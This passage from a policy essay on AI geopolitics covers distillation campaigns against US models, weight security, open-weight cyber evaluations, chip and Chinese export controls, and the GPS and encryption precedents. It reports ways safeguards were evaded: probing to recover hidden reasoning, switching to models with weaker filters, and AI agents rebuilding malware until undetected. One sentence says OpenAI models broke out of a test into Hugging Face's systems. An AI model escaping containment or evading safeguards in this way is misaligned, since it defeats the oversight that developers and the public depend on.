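Thieves also use legitimate customers' accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped them.

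In the earlier example, the holder's model was worth 100 a month to a user and the fallback 80, so a user who was cut off lost 20 a month. If that user can still reach the model through resold accounts three-quarters of the time, the average value falls only to 95, a loss of 5 a month.

This market would be much less useful to the banks and ministries that a holder might most want to pressure. A bank that sent its code through a transfer station would reveal its weaknesses to a reseller that may sell its records, and the bank couldn't be sure which model had checked the code.

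Some users of Chinese models took a similar risk without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi when they uploaded surveillance records of a single person. DeepSeek forwarded requests that contained working credentials for a Russian government database. The evasion strengthened what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, because it let an American company see work that its own rules should have kept off its servers.

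Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against the whole group together. Even so, when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

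Stricter identity checks would catch more of these accounts, but they would also put off honest customers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate in April that companies have to balance preventing misuse against ease of use, and that their efforts had met with mixed success so far. Uren points out that the export controls of June 2026 probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models.

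Uren expects more from penalties on particular companies, but Washington has been reluctant to impose them. Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department had been due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist, but that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The United States controls access to the models Chinese developers want, but Uren concludes that it lacks the leverage to make them stop copying those models.

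### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer collects a large set of questions, has a stronger model (the teacher) answer them, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar answers. In the 2015 method that gave the technique its name, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all its possible outputs. But a hosted model usually returns only text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" now mostly refers to training on text written by a stronger model.

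If x is a question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the fragments of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to the fragment that the teacher actually wrote. The total falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher.

A student model usually learns more from an answer that includes the teacher model's reasoning, so Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic says that several Chinese developers found ways to recover the full reasoning. One tested different techniques in more than 12,000 requests. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

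The teacher model can also grade the student model's work, write exercises for it or clean up its training data. Anthropic says Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, had Claude do all three.

The student model gains some of the teacher's skills, but not its weights or the filters that run alongside it. It may also lack abilities that the questions never drew on. However, Anthropic says its own research found that some abilities spread beyond the subjects covered, so a distilled model could help with dangerous cyber or biological work even when the copied exchanges contained little about either.

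### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid their source, and that the employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). OpenAI also said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) covers the memo but does not give the number of exchanges.

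In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 false accounts. In June, it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 more. In September, it reported on campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
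| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their counts can't be added. Anthropic gave no September count for MiniMax or SenseTime. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company and collected the conversations that passed through it. Someone who buys such records doesn't need an account, so the provider has no buyer's account to close.

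The counts show that evasion was widespread, but they are a poor measure of how much the copying improved anyone's models. Some of the exchanges were customers' requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these, but does not say how many became training data. The exchanges also differ in value, since a thousand difficult programming tasks with full reasoning may improve a student model more than a million short replies.

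In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies also believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The agencies' evidence has problems with its dates. In their advisory, they say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 came out. The agencies may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

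It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Moonshot had little time to do this, because Fable 5 was public for only three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Anthropic's own account of Moonshot's campaign mainly discusses Anthropic's Opus models and does not mention Fable 5.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* reported in June that Alibaba hadn't responded either. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accusing Anthropic of kicking away the ladder and hiding its own misuse of data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used without permission.

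China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American agencies on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the claims groundless and describing distillation as a common, neutral technique. The ministry said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. The longer version in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also accuses American companies of abusing their dominance by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their terms.

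The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic also calls legitimate and widely used. But Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, whereas Anthropic complains that people lied to get access to a model they were barred from using. The ministry's argument that the restrictions are unfair doesn't rebut the allegations about false identities and stolen cards.

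### How much capability passes this way

Two small experiments suggest that the benefit of distillation depends heavily on what the student model can already do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked answers from mid-sized OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. When it was trained on questions and answers without the reasoning, it reached only 3%. On MATH, a harder set, it scored between 12% and 16% with the worked answers, only slightly better than the 11% it reached without them.

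*DistillGuard* (2026) used a stronger student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Distillation barely changed its score on a set of 500 maths problems, which went from 68.4% to 67.8%. Training on answers without reasoning reduced the score to 31.4%, so when a teacher's reasoning is hidden, copying its answers can make the student worse. The teacher was another Qwen model, so its answers may have contained little that was new to the student. Both students were also hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model, so the experiments can't show what Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

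Experts disagree about how much those companies gain from distillation. Interconnects judged that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have had a negligible effect, while Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader. DeepSeek's July count is about 80 times larger, so that judgement may no longer hold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a student model a very good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

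Anthropic and the American agencies think distillation matters much more. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so and uses the distillation campaigns to argue for tighter chip controls, but unlike its critics, it has seen the traffic.

Another dispute is over how good the copies are. A White House memorandum of 23 April said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals, even if they look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. In the July test, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models by a wide margin in finding and exploiting flaws, which supports the White House's claim.

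The effect of a complete cut-off depends on whether distillation is central to the copier's progress or only a supplement. In the earlier example, the fallback improved by 4 a month and closed the gap of 20 in five months, leaving the user with a total loss of 50. Suppose distillation has already raised the fallback from 80 to 88. The gap is now 12 and closes in three months, with a total loss of only 18, so the holder has lost most of its leverage. Suppose instead that the fallback starts at 80 and half its monthly improvement comes from continuing to distil the holder's model. A cut-off that stopped the copying would slow the fallback's improvement to 2 a month. The gap would take ten months to close, and the total loss would be 100, twice that in the earlier example.

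A complete cut-off would hurt its targets more than it first appears if the American agencies are right about distillation, and less if their critics are right. Either way, a provider cannot easily make the cut-off complete.

Restricting access to a few vetted customers seems to work better. Anthropic says it has not seen anyone try to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* could suggest that Alibaba copied Mythos Preview directly, but Uren describes Anthropic as claiming that the campaign would help Chinese companies reach Mythos Preview's level sooner.) Anthropic made the statement about distillation before it opened a tier of Mythos access to individuals in October, with no default limit on users, and each customer it adds is another possible source of copied answers.

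Filters also help a company keep its exclusive position, but only as far as competing providers have them. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities before releasing GLM 5.3. Anthropic says its filters frustrated this attempt, and that Zhipu's staff then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they considered the safeguards on those weaker.

### Stolen weights

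Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, including those the provider withholds from the public. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their filters, a thief with the weights of one would also have the other. Any refusals trained into the model would remain, but further training can often remove them.

The thief would still need chips to run the model and engineers who know how to run it, and it would not get the next version. If the holder's model improves by 4 a month and the thief can't improve its copy, the thief is 20 behind again after five months. In the meantime, a threat to withhold the stolen version has no effect on the thief, and the holder may not know why. The thief can also use the model to attack the holder, or to find and repair flaws in its own systems before the holder attacks.

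*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
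| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought the fifth level was not yet possible and would probably need help from national-security agencies. The fourth and fifth levels matter most for a claim of leverage over China, because China has both the strongest reason to steal the model and a large intelligence service.

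AI may have made these definitions out of date, because they measure an attacker partly by the number of people involved. Anthropic reported in September that individuals and small groups using Claude had kept up attacks on several victims at once, which would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It also described a group linked to Russian espionage whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Ten people with such tools may be able to do what RAND expected of a much larger team, so a company that reached the third level in 2024 would have to keep improving its defences to stay at that level.

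Developers' own security standards aim below the top of RAND's scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is close to RAND's third level, but slightly weaker against insiders. These standards describe a company's aims, and outsiders can rarely check whether it meets them, because publishing its weaknesses would help thieves.

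One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model the size of Kimi K3 fills about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. If outgoing traffic is limited to one megabyte a second, copying the model out would take about 32 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit is much less useful against someone who can physically remove a disk that holds the weights.

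The main American accusations of 2026 concern accounts, outputs and conversation records rather than stolen weights. The best-known earlier leaks of weights came from people with legitimate access. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither leak involved a foreign state breaking into a developer's servers to steal a frontier model. Such a theft could still have happened without becoming public, since the thief would want to keep it secret and the company might never find out.

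Protecting the weights also doesn't guarantee control of the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

### What security costs

Hendrycks and colleagues consider fixing known flaws in a developer's computers manageable, but think it is harder to stop insiders and to balance security with productivity. Researchers work faster when many of them can run, change and inspect a model. A company can make theft harder by giving fewer people access to the weights, requiring a second person to approve each use and disconnecting its research machines from the internet, but it will then improve its models more slowly.

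Strict security is worthwhile when the lead it is expected to protect from theft exceeds the lead lost to slower development. Suppose the holder leads a rival by 20 points, and both improve by 4 points a month. If strict security slows the holder by a tenth, its lead shrinks by 0.4 points a month, which adds up to a loss of 28.8 point-months over a year. If the rival instead stole the model at the start of the year and could build on it, the holder would lose its whole 20-point lead for 12 months, or 240 point-months. Strict security is therefore worthwhile in this example if it reduces the chance of such a theft by more than 12 percentage points.

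Over two years, the loss from slower research is 115.2 and the loss from theft is 480, so strict security has to reduce the chance of theft by at least 24 percentage points to be worthwhile. It is therefore easiest to justify for a short period when the lead is especially valuable. A holder that maintains strict security for years may lose its lead because its research slows down.

Protecting a model's weights also limits sales. A ministry that fears a cut-off would like the weights on its own servers, but each installation is another place from which they can be stolen or leaked, as Mistral found when a customer's employee leaked one of its models. A developer that refuses such installations protects its lead and its power to revoke access, but gives the ministry a reason to choose a supplier that will agree.

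### When ideas and staff move

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States can't preserve its lead by denying others its technology. They say that three years of tightening chip controls produced no lasting gap and may have pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models of their own. They also cite figures that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. Rules that treat foreigners as a security risk could therefore drive away the people who created the lead.

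The June order did not cover American citizens or permanent residents, who include many foreign-born engineers, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate its effect when they say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these companies' engineers out of their own models. But their broader point doesn't depend on that claim. Engineers who change jobs can't take a model's weights without stealing them, but they do take their knowledge of which methods worked and which failed, and no export control can remove it.

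However, the movement of researchers favors the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. It also finds that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power. Others can copy those innovations, but they start later and have fewer chips to test them on.

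A leaked idea is most useful to those who already have the chips and engineers to use it. Chinese developers have both, so U.S. secrecy delays them only for a limited time. A ministry in a country with no frontier developer can read the same research papers and still be unable to build the model. The ministry benefits from a leak only if someone who can use the idea offers the resulting model to others.

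## Rival suppliers and open-weight models

The Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all published model weights that a ministry in a country with no frontier developer could download. American developers also compete with one another for the same customers. How much a holder can demand therefore depends on how soon another supplier has something nearly as good and whether the target can run it.

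### How long a lead lasts

Researchers usually measure how far a model lags behind the frontier by finding the older frontier model it matches, then counting the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI does this for general ability, using an index that combines scores from many tests. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average covers both open and closed models. It also combines mathematics, programming and other skills, so it is a poor guide to the lag on any one task.

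AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) applies the same method only to the cyber skills of open-weight models. AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks and on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
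| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and taking programs apart to see how they work. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest require at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched February's closed models at every level of difficulty. On the network, it matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

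These results are usually summarized as a lag of four to seven months, which is the figure for GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But all the closed models in the comparison came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

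The length of a lead also depends on whether a company or a country holds it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, so Anthropic was well ahead of its nearest competitor for weeks at most. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. American competitors limit Anthropic's leverage but not the US government's, which depends on the longer lag between American models and everyone else's.

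### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. It later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With one success in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps in AISI's April test. If the two tests are comparable, K3 trailed by about five months on this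 measure, which fits AISI's other results.

The second test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. An early milestone is crashing V8, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

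K3 failed in all 41 tries, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Google has also spent years strengthening V8, so a model that fails against it may still write working exploits for neglected software.

The comparison overstates what ordinary customers could do with the closed models, because the evaluators switched off safeguards that the public versions keep on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

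UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. K3 succeeded once on The Last Ones, where the network had no active defenders, as in AISI's earlier tests.

### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

The best closed models completed the network six or seven times as often as K3, despite a lag of only five months, and wrote working exploits where K3 wrote none. One reason is that small differences in skill compound over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time completes the attack about one time in ten (0.93^32 ≈ 0.10), while one that succeeds 98.7% of the time completes it about two times in three. On a test of single steps, the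 two models would score less than six percentage points apart.

Giving credit for partial progress can hide a gap in the same way. K3 scored a third higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but neither model produced a complete exploit, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article mentions distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness, which would make sense if the teacher models' filters had withheld their best cyber answers. A half-finished exploit is also less useful to an attacker than to a defender, who may need only a crash to prove that a flaw exists.

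Neither test measured how well K3 repairs software. If a bank mainly wanted to find and fix flaws in its own code, it might therefore lose much less by switching from an American model to K3 than the scores suggest. The scores are more relevant to leverage by threat of use, because a state with one of the leading closed models could build attacks that a rival relying on K3 could not.

### Chips as a second gate

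Anyone who downloads an open model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 needs about 35 H100s just to hold its weights. Occasional use is affordable because users can rent chips by the hour. AISI estimated that a full run at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. But a country that wanted to move all its banks, hospitals and ministries to an open model within a month would need a great many chips at once, and American export law covers most suitable ones.

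On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended that law to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The rule works by controlling the chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. National Law Review (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through an intermediary, and chips already in place if their owner later starts renting them to such a customer. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

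The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Those chips have enough memory for about 20 copies of Kimi K3, but they are far too few to train a model like it. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates quoted in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about two years to match that.

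The rule therefore restricts training and large services, but a Chinese company can still run a modest service from abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, and advises operators with several sites to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from that of other customers.

Another part of the rule gives Washington leverage over countries that aren't its rivals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. When reviewing applications, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The rule therefore attaches a demand to access, which the June order on Anthropic's models did not do. A Malaysian data-centre company can download Kimi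 K3 without Washington's permission, but its supplier now needs a licence to sell it new chips to run the model. Sales to an American company building a data centre in Malaysia are exempt, as long as the supplier files monthly reports.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in April 2026, argues that chips are not a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers and resellers get around the controls, and developers such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less hardware. Countries also benefit from spreading AI through their economies, which often doesn't require the largest models. The paper adds that Washington has been inconsistent, tightening the rules under President Biden and then allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips subject to a 25% tariff, which makes it hard for allies to plan. It proposes several layers of control, including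 checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls will stop Chinese AI or change Chinese policy, but they apply less well to smaller countries. DeepSeek's engineers can design a model that needs fewer chips, but a Thai company that only wants to run someone else's model can't do much about a shortage. The Emirati company G42 gave up Chinese equipment partly to get American chips. K3's failures on the hardest tasks are also what one would expect if a shortage of computing power were still slowing Chinese developers, although the failures could have other causes.

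### China's draft controls on weights

On 16 October 2026, about a month before the American rule, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to the commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

For large models, the draft covers the weights, source code, design and training methods. ChinaTalk explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

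- training that used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- at least two trillion weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or number of requests.

As of 20 October, no Chinese model was thought to have met the first test. The largest had used about a fifth of the computation it requires. Four models met the second: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The third is the broadest, because the draft doesn't specify which rankings count. Any Chinese model good enough to replace an American one would probably appear in at least one top ten.

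Accounts of the draft differ on whether the size test depends on a model's training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the test as applying to models trained on "important data", Chinese law's term for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats such data as a separate reason for control, so a large model could need a licence whatever its training data.

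The draft would also prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence to export AI technology that helps find software flaws. The commerce ministry listed both in answers to reporters, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

According to the same answers, a large model that needs a licence in one form can go abroad without one in another.

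| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft | Can the developer cut them off? |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | No licence | Yes |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic | Yes |
| As a light version on their own devices | No licence | Not easily |
| As weights delivered to a customer | Licence | Not easily |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence | No |
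| As weights that are already public | No licence | No |

The draft requires a licence for most new transfers of model weights, which a Chinese company can't take back. It doesn't restrict hosted services, since the company can cut off access to those later. But it makes a large exception for open-source releases. The ministry said developers would get permission almost as soon as they filed for it. If officials keep to that, Moonshot could publish its next model much as it published K3, though it would have to apply first, which would give officials a chance to delay a release they dislike.

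Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control, even if the deal was already in progress. It must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision in which the ministry required registration while the catalogue was still a draft, and thinks Beijing wants the information to help it decide what to license. The comment period ended on 15 November, but the registration requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

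The ministry says the controls aren't directed at any country and will prevent misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure. But the catalogue has given Beijing leverage before. In recent years it has mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets. The listing gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

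The ministry also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A country that wanted reliable access to Chinese weights would then have a reason to join.

### Open models as insurance

A state that uses American models can treat Chinese open models as a backup in case it loses access. Some companies already rely on them for everyday work. Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft controls could leave Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models unsure about future releases.

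A state keeps any copy it has downloaded, but the copy falls further behind the frontier model over time. In the earlier example, where the frontier model improves by 4 a month, a gap of 20 would grow to 68 after a year if new open releases stopped.

Beijing would have good reason to keep publishing open-weight models during an American cut-off, because Chinese developers would win customers that Washington had driven away. These models are less reliable insurance for a country that might also have a dispute with China, such as India, which has a disputed border with it. Beijing might also keep the strongest models closed for its own safety.

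Washington could also act against Chinese open models. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and in June members of both parties proposed barring federal agencies from using AI from China and other adversaries. The Straits Times mentions that Chinese developers also worry about possible American sanctions. None of these measures would delete a copy from a server in Jakarta. But Zhipu also offers its models through Amazon Web Services, and customers who rent them there would lose access if sanctions forced American cloud companies to drop Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models are more capable as a hedge, and more politically exposed, than people usually assume.

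The claim that diffusion defeats leverage is therefore mostly right for a fixed level of ability. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, a threat to withhold that level of ability loses most of its force in about half a year, as long as the target has chips and someone keeps publishing weights. A holder that keeps improving its models can still withhold the newest ones.

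Diffusion can also weaken a state's threats to attack. Because K3's weights are public, any criminal group that can rent enough chips can use the model to attack a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold there. Defenders therefore have to close the easy ways in, whatever the US and Chinese governments do, and a hostile state can no longer use the ones they close.

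## How dependent states reduce their exposure

An open-weight model protects a dependent state only if the state has prepared to run it. Many writers expect states to prepare as soon as a holder uses its leverage, so that using the leverage destroys it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion encourages states to stop relying on the holder, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. Froman, in *America is risking its biggest asset*, gives the example of the Strait of Hormuz. Iran restricted shipping there during the recent war, and about 40% of the region's crude oil now travels by other routes, up from 17% before the war.

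That figure may exaggerate how far buyers and sellers have adapted. If 17 of every 100 barrels used to bypass the strait, and traffic through it then fell from 83 barrels to 25, the bypass share would rise to about 40% without any new pipeline. Older cases better show how long it takes states to end their dependence.

### Satellite navigation

The United States launched its first GPS satellite in 1978 and spent about $12 billion on the initial constellation. Until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so a user's calculated position could be off by about 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis.

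Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. The European Commission proposed it in 1999, the first test satellite launched in December 2005, and initial services began in December 2016. The initial constellation cost about €10 billion. China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski also count Russia's GLONASS as a response to American control, and put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. GLONASS is a weaker example because the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1982 as part of its military competition with the United States. Russia let the system decay in the 1990s and restored full coverage in 2011.

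Europe took about 17 years to get Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, from proposal to working service. Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal near the start of that period, but Europe continued the project. It paid for insurance against losing access to GPS, although there is no well-known case of Washington winning a concession from an ally by threatening to cut it off. European phones still use GPS together with Galileo, but Europe could now manage without GPS.

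Satellite navigation is only partly comparable to AI. A constellation that locates a ship to within a few metres stays good enough for decades, as long as someone replaces the satellites, whereas an AI model that matches the frontier today will trail it within months.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days, using the computers at his research institute. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years.

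The controls gave Washington something to bargain with. From the end of 1996, American companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. Washington also made exceptions for customers it trusted. Exported web browsers switched to 128-bit keys when they reached a site with a special certificate, which at first only financial institutions could get. In 1999 Washington extended the scheme to online merchants, insurers and health organisations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetted tiers work on much the same principle.

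Anyone willing to install a separate program could already avoid these conditions. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption code. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. The controls lasted about nine years after a good substitute appeared, partly because most people used whatever came with their browser. They also did lasting damage, since researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weakened encryption.

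Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight models, which people can also copy at almost no cost. However, PGP ran on a home computer, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A 128-bit key is also still too long to guess after a quarter of a century, whereas a bank's flaw-finding model has to keep up with the models attackers use.

### Britain and the bomb

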